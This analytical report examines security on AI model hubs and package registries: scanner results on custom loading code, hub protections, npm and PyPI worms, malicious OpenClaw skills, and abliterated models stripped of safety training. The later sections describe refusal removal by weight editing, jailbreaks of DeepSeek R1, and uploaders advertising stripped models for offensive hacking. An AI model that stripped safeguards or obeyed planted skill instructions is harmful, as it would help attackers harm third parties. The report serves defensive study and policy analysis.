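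The number of new repositories with custom code on Hugging Face rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues connect the peak to the release of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 that month, but Qwen3 came out on 29 April, too late to explain much of it. OpenCSG grew much more suddenly, gaining 1,013 such repositories in June 2024 and 3,863 in August, together 79% of its total, around the time it introduced its copying feature. Much of the code on OpenCSG therefore probably first appeared elsewhere.

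### Weak code and malicious code

Weak code contains a mistake or risky practice that someone else might exploit, while malicious code is written to do harm. The difference is especially important for custom loading code, because an author who wants to attack users can write the attack into the file instead of relying on a mistake, and it can run once the user consents. A weakness matters when a third party can reach it, for instance by sending specially written text to a server that runs the model.

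Siddiq and colleagues looked for weak code with three static analysers, programs that examine code without running it. Bandit searches Python files for risky functions and settings. Semgrep compares code with a collection of patterns. CodeQL turns the code into a database and can follow data from one function to another. For malicious code they used YARA, which searches files for signatures, sequences of text or bytes typical of known malware. They took 7,657 YARA rules from 25 public collections.

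| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 of 2,107,935 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 of 192,556 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 of 68,736 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 of 16 | 75% | 12.5% | None | 75% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 of 26 | 46.2% | 38.5% | None | 11.5% |

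The last four columns give the share of repositories with custom code in which each program found something. The hubs rank differently depending on the program. Of the three large hubs, OpenCSG has by far the highest rate with Bandit and the lowest with the other three programs. ModelScope has the lowest rate with Bandit and the highest with Semgrep. The percentages for the two small hubs are high, but one repository on PyTorch Hub changes its rate by almost four percentage points.

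The hubs also hold different kinds of models. On Hugging Face, 64.4% of the custom models generate text, compared with 21.8% on OpenCSG. Those on ModelScope are mostly for scientific and other specialised uses. Different kinds of models need different code, so the hubs' rates could differ even if every author were equally careful.

Many of the findings are also trivial. About 78% of Bandit's roughly 95,000 findings on Hugging Face concern assert statements, which stop a program if a condition isn't met. Bandit flags these statements because Python can be set to skip them, which makes them unreliable for security. In code that builds a neural network, they usually check that two grids of numbers have matching sizes. The most common serious finding on the site appeared only 56 times.

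Another 10,097 findings on Hugging Face are supposed passwords written into the code. Bandit looks for these partly by variable name, and "token" is one of the names it flags. In most software a token is a kind of password, but in a language model it is a piece of text. Bandit can therefore flag code that defines a model's end-of-sentence token. This probably accounts for many of the findings, although the study does not break them down.

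CodeQL has a similar problem. More than 98% of its alerts on Hugging Face warn of timing attacks, in which an outsider learns a secret by measuring how long a program takes to reject wrong guesses. A program that loads a model rarely checks passwords. Siddiq and colleagues take the alerts as a sign of poor security habits, but the alerts may only show that CodeQL's rules suit web applications better than models.

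Semgrep's results are more useful. Most of the weaknesses it classified involve deserialization. These include custom code that loads pickle data, so a second file could put users at risk even if the main weights are in safetensors. Semgrep also found 494 uses on Hugging Face of a function that runs text as a program, which is dangerous if an outsider can supply the text. However, the rule with the most matches, 42% of the total, looks for the numerical library NumPy inside PyTorch code, which is common and rarely a security problem.

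### No confirmed malware

YARA flagged 2,562 repositories on Hugging Face, but 82.5% of the matches there were for JT, a file format for 3D engineering models. Such files would be odd to find in Python code, so most of these matches are probably coincidences. The next most common rules detect references to virtual machines, simulated computers that security researchers use to study malware. Some malware checks for them and stays inactive if it finds one, but ordinary software also has reasons to check. On Hugging Face, the rules for two virtual machines had exactly 1,260 matches each, which suggests that the same text triggered both.

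Siddiq and colleagues say in their results that these matches are not confirmed malicious behaviour, but their conclusion calls them malicious code. The description in the results is the right one, so the study has no confirmed case of malware among some 46,000 repositories. The four malware scanners that the researchers also ran found nothing.

The study shows that attacks through custom loading code were not common enough in 2025 for four malware scanners and a large collection of signatures to find one clear case. Some of this code may still have been malicious, because the tools could recognise only known patterns. The study's data also ends about a year before the fake Qwen2 campaign began.

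### What developers misunderstand

Siddiq and colleagues also searched forums and programming sites for discussions of the consent setting. The search returned more than 13,000 problem reports on GitHub alone, so they kept only the GitHub reports and proposed code changes that mentioned the setting in the title. Two of the researchers judged which discussions were relevant, and a more experienced colleague settled the disputed cases. The two researchers had a kappa score of 0.50, which means they achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

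This left 612 discussions. Of these, 519 were problem reports or proposed code changes on GitHub, so the sample represents people who develop software more than people who only use models. People also tend to write about a setting when it causes trouble. The discussions can show what kinds of confusion exist but are poor evidence of how common each kind is.

Some developers thought the setting only let the library read a model's description. Others confused it with choosing a version and believed that pinning the version also gave consent. Both mistakes can lead someone to allow code they never intended to run. Some knew the risk and tried to avoid it by copying the repository and editing its files. This lets them inspect the code, but they have to maintain their copy and may miss later security fixes.

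Many complaints had nothing to do with security. Models failed to load on hosted services that prohibit outside code, or after an update to the library. Several public rankings of models also forbid the setting, which excludes models that need it. Developers asked Hugging Face to add popular custom models to Transformers itself. This would be one of the better solutions, because the library's maintainers would review the code once and users would no longer have to consent to it. It is practical for a model with millions of users, but less so for an experimental one that few people will load.

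### What each hub documents

Siddiq and colleagues compared the hubs' protections by reading each hub's documentation, public policies and, where available, source code, as of October 2025. They recorded only what they could find there, so "None documented" in the table does not prove that a protection is missing. They did not compare ways of reporting a malicious model, so the last column relies on the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

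| Hub | Checks on uploads | Consent to run code | Warnings | Verified publishers | Response to reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Automatic scans after each commit | Setting, off by default | On the website | Badges for organisations, identity only | Removed repositories in 2025 and 2026 |
| ModelScope | None documented | Setting, off by default since a correction to its library | Only after download | None documented | Removed accounts in 2026 |
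| OpenCSG | None documented in 2025; a scanner by 2026 | None documented | None documented | None documented | No known case |
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review code before publication | None documented | None documented | Maintainers approve every contribution | No known case |
| PyTorch Hub | None documented | Question before loading code | In the documentation and when loading | None documented | No known case |

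Hugging Face has the most protections, but it scans files only after they are on the site, so a program can download and run new code before the scans finish. The site displays a notice on repositories that need custom code, but the example code that people copy from model pages into their own programs has no such warning beside it.

OpenMMLab is the only one of the five hubs where a person checks the code before users can get it. This works for 16 repositories and could also work for millions, because only new repositories with custom code would need a review. Hugging Face gained 4,898 of these in its busiest month, or about 163 a day. At half an hour each, they would take 82 hours a day, the work of about ten full-time reviewers. In August 2025, when Hugging Face gained 1,258, three would have been enough. Many fine-tunes probably contain the same code as the original model, so a hub could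 compare fingerprints and skip files it had already approved. Reviewers would also need to check later changes, as the altered templates in the GGUF trojan case show.

Four of the five hubs have little or no documented scanning. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report in *ShadowPickle* that malicious test files got past the defences of Hugging Face, OpenCSG, ModelScope and GitHub, but only Hugging Face's scanners had examined the files. One of its five scanners flagged two of the three types of file. OpenCSG's scanner did not process the upload, and ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for models.

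### What the Chinese hubs publish about security

The Chinese hubs ModelScope and OpenCSG have less documented protection than Hugging Face. In the security chapter of ModelScope's April 2026 report on open-source AI, 戴 and colleagues argue that openness itself makes models safer, because thousands of developers can test an open model and share the problems they find. The chapter also presents tools on the hub for evaluating models, as well as guardrail models that filter dangerous requests and answers, but it does not mention scanning uploaded files for malware.

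The chapter's examples show both the strength and the limits of this argument. After DeepSeek released R1, several security companies tested it and found ways to make it ignore its restrictions, which was easier because they had the weights. Another company found a DeepSeek database exposing sensitive information, but the database was part of DeepSeek's own online systems, so anyone could have found it without the weights. In the third example, unreviewed plug-ins for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, brought in malicious instructions. Its developers added protections after users reported problems, so the first users bore the risk.

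戴 and colleagues also write that attention has moved from AI security, which protects systems against attackers, towards AI safety, which concerns AI's effects on people. This may explain why the chapter focuses on what models say and do. A file that steals passwords is a security problem, and a guardrail model would not stop it.

### Chinese rules on identity and malware

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires services that let people publish information to obtain their users' real identities, often through a phone number registered in the person's name. This can help police trace an uploader, but it is less useful to someone choosing a model, because it does not show whether the uploader is honest, and attackers can use stolen or purchased accounts. The fake Qwen2 campaign had linked accounts on ModelScope, although nobody has reported what identity details their owner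 gave.

The Chinese law also requires online services to remove information that is illegal to publish, including forbidden political or sexual content, and to keep a record and inform the authorities. A separate rule bans anyone from distributing software that contains malicious programs. A software download service that knows a user has done so must stop serving that user, remove the program and report it.

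It is unclear whether the law covers models on a hub, because it does not mention model hubs and a file of weights is less obviously software than a Python program. Custom loading code would be the easiest to cover, because it is an ordinary program. The duty to remove malware also depends on the service knowing about it. The law sets general security duties for download services but does not specifically require a hub to scan every model, so a hub that removes malware only after a complaint could argue that it had complied.

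ModelScope and Hugging Face work under very different laws, yet both removed accounts after complaints about the fake Qwen2 models. The case is weak evidence about how much the law influences hubs, since both companies would have had good commercial reasons to remove a program that hijacks their users' servers.

### Weaker scanning or less disclosure

The sources agree that ModelScope's users see less evidence of scanning than Hugging Face's users do. It is harder to tell whether ModelScope also scans less. Siddiq and colleagues report that it has no scanning, citing the GitHub page of its software library. That page describes a program that runs on users' computers, so the company would have no particular reason to explain there what its servers do.

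OpenCSG shows why missing documentation is weak evidence that a hub has no scanner. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented scanner there in 2025, but Pradhan and colleagues name one, Gentel, in 2026. OpenCSG either added Gentel in the meantime or already had it and hadn't documented it. Gentel's failure to process the test upload is better evidence of a weakness than the missing documentation, although the test covered only one repository.

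The same test is less informative about ModelScope. The hub reported nothing wrong with the files, which could mean either that it had no scanner or that a scanner running in the background missed the problems. Four of Hugging Face's five scanners also found nothing wrong with any of the files.

ModelScope's parent company has the technology to scan files. Alibaba Cloud's *恶意文件检测SDK* describes a service that checks stored files for viruses, including ransomware and programs that mine cryptocurrency. By default, the service does not unpack compressed files, so it would need different settings to check the contents of an ordinary PyTorch model, which is a compressed archive. No public document shows that ModelScope uses the service. If ModelScope scanned every upload, it would probably mention this in a chapter about its own contribution to security.

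ModelScope probably scans less than Hugging Face, but the evidence is mostly a lack of public information about its scanning. Researchers could get better evidence by using a standard harmless file that almost every antivirus program reports as a virus. With the hubs' permission, they could upload it to each one and record whether the hub blocked it, displayed a warning or did nothing. This would test only basic antivirus scanning, but it would distinguish hubs that scan without saying so from those that don't scan.

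The differences between hubs matter less for custom loading code than for pickle files. Hugging Face's scanners did not stop people from downloading the fake Qwen2 models, so ModelScope users may have been hardly more exposed to this kind of attack. The consent setting gives similar protection on both hubs, and its flaws were in software on the user's computer, where a hub's scanners have limited effect.

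American policymakers have focused more on where a model was developed than on where people download it. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees called Chinese open-weight models a security risk, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They recommended keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That would exclude a genuine Qwen model downloaded from Hugging Face, an American site, but would not address an American model that somebody had copied to another hub and repackaged with malicious loading code.

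## What package registries do that model hubs do not

Package registries faced malicious uploads long before model hubs did. A package is code written for reuse, and a registry is a website where programmers publish and download packages. npm, the registry for JavaScript, belongs to GitHub, and PyPI, the registry for Python, belongs to a non-profit foundation. As on Hugging Face, anyone with an account can publish without prior review, and the code runs with the user's permissions.

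The registries were slow to catch malware at first. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) reports 339 newly discovered malicious packages on npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language. One in five had been online for more than 400 days and had over 1,000 downloads. PyPI (2025) dealt with 66% of that year's malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. These times start when somebody reports a package, so they exclude the time it was online before anyone noticed, which can still be years. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious npm packages from a campaign that began in August 2023.

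### The Shai-Hulud worm

In September 2025 a worm (a program that copies itself) called Shai-Hulud spread through npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys and published them on GitHub. If one of the keys gave access to npm, the worm used it to add itself to the developer's own packages, which could then infect anyone who installed them.

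Several security companies published analyses between 15 and 17 September. On 16 September, Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) put the number at more than 500. npm removed the infected versions, but a new version of the worm appeared in November.

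A descendant called ChainDrop attacked on 4 August 2026. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reconstructs the attack almost minute by minute. The attacker took over the GitHub account of the developer of keyv, a storage library with about 150 million downloads a week. The project built and published its releases automatically, so the attacker only had to add the malware to the source code and start a release.

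| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:35 | The infected version of keyv appears on npm |
| 10:17 | Somebody posts the first public warning on GitHub |
| 10:28 | The last of ten more infected packages by the same developer appears |
| 10:39 | npm begins removing infected versions |
| About 11:15 | npm offers a clean version of keyv again |
| 13:20 | The worm has reached 433 packages belonging to other people and companies |
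| 18:10 | At least two infected versions are still the ones npm offers by default |

The worm spread faster than npm could clean up, although keyv was back to normal after about 100 minutes. Likhith counted 444 infected packages, and Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) reports more than 430. Counts of infected versions differ more. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gives over 1,300, while Likhith found 2,212, because the worm republished dozens of old versions of many packages. The two billion monthly installs in Muncaster's headline are the packages' normal traffic, and nobody has published the number of infected installs.

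Scanning did not keep all malware out of the registries. In September 2026, Aikido found an already documented version of Shai-Hulud in four new npm releases that had passed npm's malware scanning (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). Later that month, a worm entered npm and PyPI at the same time (Antipov, 2026, *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*).

### LiteLLM and 119,000 downloads

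PyPI's *Incident Report* (April 2026) gives figures that are missing for most malicious models. It covers an attack on LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs use language models from many companies. The attacker obtained a key for publishing LiteLLM after compromising Trivy, a security scanner the project depended on. The infected versions stole passwords and keys from anyone who installed them.

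PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the project 1 hour and 12 minutes later. In those two and a half hours, the infected versions had more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or some 258,000 in the same period, so nearly half of all installs fetched the malware. These users' software was set to install the latest version.

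The five malicious GGUF repositories on Hugging Face had 2,807 downloads, and the oldest was online for about a week. The compromised LiteLLM package had over 40 times as many downloads in a fraction of the time. An attacker who takes over a popular package reaches its users automatically, while someone who uploads a new model has to attract users first. Fast removal matters more to registries than to model hubs, which helps explain why registries have invested more in it.

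### Quarantine

Until 2024, PyPI's administrators could do little about a suspicious project except delete it, which was practically irreversible. The site had one full-time security employee, so malware could stay online while administrators were away. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes how an administrator can now hide a project from installation programs and stop its owner from changing it, while keeping all the files. If the suspicion proves wrong, the administrator can restore the project.

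PyPI's administrators quarantined about 140 projects between August and December 2024 and cleared only one. Its author had deliberately made the code hard to read, which PyPI forbids, and then corrected it. PyPI has since automated part of the process by giving more weight to reports from trusted researchers, and enough of these reports trigger a quarantine without an administrator. The quarantine still has to wait for the reports to arrive. Telnyx, another package compromised in the LiteLLM campaign, was quarantined this way 3 hours and 42 minutes after it was uploaded.

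As designed in 2024, quarantine applies to a whole project, so users also lose access to its clean older versions. PyPI accepted this because at the time attackers rarely compromised established projects. Quarantining a project as widely used as LiteLLM cuts off many more users.

Hugging Face can disable a repository, which stops new downloads, but its scanning documentation doesn't describe a temporary block while someone investigates. PyPI has reversed only one of about 140 such blocks, which suggests that researchers' reports would be a far more reliable trigger than scanner alarms. Security companies found most of the malicious models of 2025 and 2026, so a hub could quarantine a repository as soon as one of a few trusted companies reported it.

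npm can rely more on scanning because malware makes up a larger share of its uploads. GitHub says that npm receives over 30,000 packages a day, that hundreds of them contain malicious code, and that a person confirms each detection before npm acts. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 are malicious, and npm uses the hypothetical scanner described earlier, which catches 95% of malicious uploads and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would raise 285 correct alarms and 297 false ones. On the hypothetical model hub, only one alarm in about 317 was correct. The same scanner would therefore give npm's reviewers far more useful work than a model hub's.

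### Short-lived publishing keys

Many registry attacks begin with a stolen publishing key, and some keys remain valid until their owner cancels them. Trusted publishing uses temporary keys instead. A project tells the registry which service builds its releases, such as GitHub Actions. For each release, the service proves its identity to the registry and receives a key that soon expires, so a thief who finds it later can't use it.

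More than 50,000 PyPI projects used trusted publishing by the end of 2025, but they accounted for just over 20% of uploaded files. GitHub's list of registries that support trusted publishing includes npm, PyPI, NuGet, RubyGems and Crates, but no model hubs.

Trusted publishing did not stop ChainDrop's first releases, because the attacker controlled the GitHub account that could start a build. npm now offers staged publishing, which might have stopped them by keeping each new version unpublished until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. The feature, announced in GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025), became available in May 2026 but is optional. Since June, npm has also made influential accounts read-only for 72 hours after a change of email address, which gives the real owner time to respond, according to GitHub.

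These measures would have helped less in the model hubs' recent cases. The fake OpenAI release, the fake Qwen2 models and the GGUF trojans all came from accounts the attackers had apparently opened themselves. PyPI says most of its malware also arrives as new packages. Hubs would still benefit from temporary keys, because an attacker with a well-known company's key could replace a model that thousands of people already trust.

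### Signed build records and waiting periods

A build record, also called provenance or an attestation, is a signed statement, which users can verify, of the source code and automated process that produced a package. In 2025, 17% of PyPI uploads had one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found build records on at least one release of 43% of sampled npm packages and 40% of sampled PyPI packages. The samples favoured packages with regular releases, so the sampled shares are probably higher than those for the registries as a whole.

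A missing record can be a warning sign. When an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library, in March 2026, they lacked the usual record. The installation program pnpm has an optional rule that rejects a release if its evidence is weaker than that of an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on real packages and past attacks and found that it has serious limits:

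- Only 17.5% of attacked npm packages had any earlier evidence for the rule to compare with.
- It blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages, 14 of them because of one security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.
- It flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access to get 15 of them past the rule by adding evidence.

The projects' own systems built ChainDrop's first releases, so those releases had valid records. The records correctly identified the source code but could not show that the code's owner had approved it. Nvidia's model signatures and Kaggle's prototype have the same limit.

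Waiting before installing new releases works better. In Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction of 12 attacks, a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of 41 malicious releases. PyPI recommends such waits, and GitHub's update tool Dependabot has used a three-day wait by default since July 2026, with an exception for security fixes. Security companies can still discover malware if everyone waits, because they scan new releases without waiting for victims. StepSecurity, Likhith's company, flagged ChainDrop's releases within minutes of publication.

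Software that downloads models could use the same rule. A three-day wait would probably have protected people from the fake OpenAI release and the AI agent's fake models. The three GGUF repositories aimed at agents were still online five or six days after upload, so a longer wait, such as a week, would have been needed to cover them. The wait would have to restart whenever a file changed, because the uploader of the GGUF trojans added the harmful templates days after the first upload. Model users would lose little security by waiting, since new weights seldom fix an urgent flaw, but many people want to try a model on the day it comes out.

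### Warning people who already have the file

Removing a package protects only people who haven't downloaded it yet. To warn the others, registries and security groups publish advisories, which are public notices that identify the affected package and versions. They published advisories for both LiteLLM and telnyx. Many advisories use the OSV format, which puts the registry, package name and version numbers in fixed fields that any program can read. OpenSSF, the group behind the common format for signing models, maintains a public database of malicious packages in the OSV format.

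A shared format lets Dependabot compare the list of packages that a project uses with GitHub's advisories and notify the project's owner of a match. Someone who installed malware before it was discovered can therefore still receive a warning.

Registries can also prevent people from reusing the names of removed packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of language models that recommend packages, found that the models suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malware. npm had replaced 13 of these packages with harmless placeholders before the models suggested them, so attackers could not register the names again. Hugging Face lacked this protection when Saraf and Balassiano registered the names of deleted accounts.

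Model hubs have no comparable system for malicious models. The main accounts of the GGUF trojans and the fake Qwen2 models do not mention an advisory in a shared format or a message to people who had downloaded the files. Flaws in the Transformers and ModelScope libraries do have advisories, because these libraries are ordinary Python packages.

Hubs could adapt the format without much difficulty. A repository's full name and commit identifier can replace a package's name and version. Hugging Face's library already saves downloaded code under its commit identifier, so a small program could compare the files on a computer with a public list of malicious commits. The hub would not need to know who had downloaded the model. If the list also contained file hashes, the program could recognise an exact copy from another hub, as KIberblick did with a copy on Ollama.

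### Copies that outlast a removal

Universities and companies run mirrors of PyPI, often to give users in their region faster downloads. Mirrors regularly fetch new packages from PyPI, but some mirroring software does not delete packages that PyPI has removed. *IntelliRadar* (2024) reports that PyPI sent mirrors no formal notice when it removed malware.

*An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) looked for 2,035 known malicious packages on 14 mirrors in China, the United States, South Korea and elsewhere. *IntelliRadar* made a similar check in 2024 and found over 1,000 malicious packages on five Chinese mirrors.

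| Mirror | Malicious packages, 2023 study | Malicious packages, 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 1,661 (81.6% of those checked) | 781 |
| Beijing Foreign Studies University | 1,638 (80.5%) | 9 |
| Tencent | 1,362 (66.9%) | 168 |
| Douban | 369 (18.1%) | 53 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 5 (0.25%) | 1 |

The 2023 percentages are probably too high, because packages that survived on a mirror were more likely to enter the sample. When PyPI had already deleted a package, Guo and colleagues tried to get it from the Tsinghua, Tencent, Alibaba or Douban mirror. The two studies also used different lists of malware, so the columns do not show exactly how much each mirror improved.

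The way an operator runs its mirror seems to matter a great deal, even under the same national law. All five mirrors are in China, yet in 2023 Alibaba Cloud's had five malicious packages and Tsinghua's had 1,661. Beijing Foreign Studies University's mirror had almost the same number as Tsinghua's that year, but only nine in the 2024 study.

People kept downloading malware after it was discovered. Guo and colleagues examined download records for 861 packages. For 622 of them (72%), more time passed between discovery and the last download than between upload and discovery. About 31% of packages had more than 100 downloads after discovery, though some of these may have come from researchers or mirrors copying files rather than from victims.

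Researchers use the copies of deleted malware that remain on mirrors. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) describes a search of 23 mirrors for malicious packages that the main registries had removed. Registries could keep these files for researchers in a restricted archive, without exposing ordinary users to them.

The clearest evidence that copies survive comes from Go, Google's programming language. Go programmers usually publish their code on GitHub, and a Google server called a proxy stores a copy of each version it delivers. If the original disappears, programs that depend on it can still be built from the copy. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) studied a 2025 campaign that used this system to spread 2,289 malicious versions of legitimate modules, the Go equivalent of packages.

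Bae and Yagemann identified 74 malicious repositories that were already gone from GitHub in June. In July they requested the corresponding versions from the proxy and received all 74. The proxy also delivered 1,577 (99.4%) of the 1,586 versions they requested in July whose GitHub repositories were gone by August. This is weaker evidence that the proxy serves versions after their repositories disappear, because many of those repositories may still have been online in July. After the researchers reported the campaign, GitHub removed 684 repositories, and Google's Go team separately dealt with 1,377 versions on the proxy.

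According to PyPI, the data that mirrors and installation programs read now includes each project's status, which can be active, archived or quarantined. A mirror can use the status to hide quarantined projects automatically, if its operator sets that up. A similar list of disabled repositories would be useful to hubs such as OpenCSG that copy models from elsewhere.

### ClawHub and the count of malicious skills

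In early 2026, ClawHub repeated many of the older registries' mistakes. It is a registry of skills, which are add-ons for the open-source AI agent OpenClaw that combine written instructions with scripts. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* quotes the security company Koi's assessment that the site had virtually no security review.

The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January 2026. Hundreds more followed, posing as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers and, under misspelled names, ClawHub's own program. Most included instructions to install another program first, which was malware that stole passwords. The GGUF trojans also relied on persuading a person to run a command. Koi (2026) made the campaign public on 1 February.

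| Count | Date | What it covers | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | Around 1 February | All 2,857 skills then on the site | 341 |
| Antiy | 5 February | ClawHub's upload history, including removed skills | 1,184 |
| Koi, update | 16 February | Continued scanning as the site passed 10,700 skills | 824 |

The counts range from 341 to 1,184 mainly because Koi's first count covered malicious skills that were on the site at the time, while Antiy's covered all that had ever been there. Antiy reports that attackers uploaded 386 malicious skills on 31 January alone, more than Koi found in its whole audit, so Koi probably also copied the list before some uploads or after some removals. Antiy counted "packages" and may have included several versions of the same skill.

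The first Koi count, 341 of 2,857 skills or about 12%, is the best guide to the risk at the time. Antiy's count is a better measure of the size of the attack. Two accounts were responsible for 1,067 of the 1,184 packages it counted. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender analysis that found malware in about 17% of the skills examined, though that share may not apply to the whole site.

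ClawHub removed most of the malicious skills within days, but 60 from one uploader were still available on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads. The site also added a way to report skills and now automatically hides any skill that three users have reported. This can hide malicious skills quickly, but somebody with three accounts could also hide a competitor's harmless skill. PyPI reduces this risk by giving more weight to reports from known researchers.

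### How far the comparison holds

Model libraries restricted automatic code execution before npm did. Transformers normally requires the user's consent before it runs code from a model's repository, while npm long let packages run scripts automatically during installation. npm's version 12, announced in June 2026, turns these scripts off by default. But the worm that entered npm and PyPI in September did not run until someone used the infected package's code, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it.

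The large size of models is partly an advantage for hubs. ChainDrop's main program took up about 0.7 MB, while a language model often takes up several gigabytes, which makes scanning slower and copying more expensive. A university that can mirror all of PyPI would struggle to store even the 2.56 petabytes of GGUF files on Hugging Face. Mirror operators therefore have a reason to copy mainly popular models, which could keep obscure malicious ones from spreading.

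Advisories are less effective for models because models can be converted to other formats. An advisory that lists the hashes of a malicious safetensors model will not identify a GGUF conversion of it. A chat template or Python file may stay the same after conversion, so advisories could also list the hashes of these parts. Changes to the weights would be much harder to trace this way.

Build records also prove less about models than about packages. If a package's source code is public, other people can inspect it and often repeat the build. Few people can repeat the training of a large model, and developers often keep the training data private. A signed record can identify the program and data that a company says it used, but outsiders would usually have no practical way to check that claim.

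The biggest obstacle to warning users is that models have no reliable list of dependencies. JavaScript and Python projects commonly list the packages they need, and tools can follow those lists through several layers of dependencies. A program that uses a model may just name it in a line of code or load a file that someone downloaded by hand. Hugging Face's "base model" field could help find fine-tunes of a malicious model, but only where uploaders filled it in correctly.

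The same lack of automatic links makes a worm like Shai-Hulud less likely to spread through a model hub. keyv reached so many computers because other widely used packages depended on it. Loading a model does not usually download and run hundreds of others. Malware in custom loading code could still steal a developer's upload key and infect that developer's models, but it would spread further only when other people loaded them.

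## Models stripped of safety training: one removal and the copies that remain

Package registries mostly remove code that harms the person who installs it. The people harmed by a model stripped of its safety training have usually never visited the hub, so the hub has to decide what to remove without complaints from them. In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed one such model, a version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking, but similar models stayed online.

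### Why scanners have nothing to find

In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a language model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. Anyone with the weights can edit that part, usually with little effect on the model's other abilities. Malware scanners don't flag the edit because it changes only numbers.

Some models advertised as "uncensored" also contain malware, as the GGUF trojans of November 2026 did, but that is a separate problem.

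### One removal in October 2026

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai presented the model in August as a boon for defenders and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once its weights were public.

One uploader then published an abliterated version on Hugging Face with offensive hacking in its name. Hugging Face took down this version. The original weights were not yet public on 14 August, so the stripped version can't have been online for more than about eight weeks. Nobody has reported who complained about it, how often people downloaded it or whether copies exist elsewhere.

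In November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another abliterated version of GLM-5.3. Users had to accept conditions to download it, and the uploader claimed that the model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts marketed stripped versions of DeepSeek's models for cyberattacks. Another uploader said a model derived from GLM-5.3 was built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and programs that record keystrokes. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

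The simplest explanation is that somebody reported the first model and nobody reported the rest. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that Hugging Face does not restrict such uploads in advance and acts only when users report them. If that is what happened here, the removal is weak evidence of which models the company considers unacceptable.

Hugging Face could check more systematically, because these uploaders usually state what their models are for. Reading 6,500 model pages at two minutes each would take about 217 hours, or a little over a working week for a team of five. But uploaders would soon learn to leave out words such as "offensive", and changing a model's description would not make it less useful to an attacker.

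### A policy about purpose

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Whether an abliterated model violates the policy depends on what "designed" means, because the model will help with all of these but will also answer a novelist's question about poisons or a nurse's question about overdoses.

Lin and colleagues treat uploading any uncensored model as a violation. Stokel-Walker points out that someone can remove a model's safeguards without designing the model for an attack. Hugging Face has left thousands of these models online, which fits Stokel-Walker's reading better. Under that reading, two repositories could hold identical weights and only the one advertised for hacking would break the rules.

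Hugging Face could avoid this oddity with a rule based on behaviour, asking each model a set of harmful questions and restricting those that answer too many. But that rule would also restrict many base models, which developers release before any safety training and researchers use as a starting point for their own work. A rule against removing safeguards would not affect base models, but it would treat a tiny stripped model that can barely write code the same as a stripped GLM-5.3.

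### From 600 models to 11,598

Estimates of how many stripped models Hugging Face holds depend mainly on what the researchers counted. The lowest comes from *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR report on the website of the radio station WYSU. It covers only abliterated models and puts their number at about 600 in 2024 and more than 6,000 two years later.

| Count | Period | What it includes | Models |
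|---|---|---|---|
| WYSU | 2024 | Abliterated models | About 600 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or with the name of a stripping tool | Over 6,500 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) | 2025 | Language models whose names, tags or descriptions matched a list of keywords | 8,608 repositories |
| Lin and colleagues | 2025 | Language models that a program classified as uncensored from their links to other models and datasets | 11,598 |

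The two academic counts from 2025 are higher than the journalists' counts from 2026, but this doesn't mean the number fell. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* searched for keywords that included "roleplay" and "unlock" as well as "uncensored", and kept ambiguous cases, so its total probably includes some models made for harmless role-playing games. The search also missed uncensored models whose uploaders used none of the keywords.

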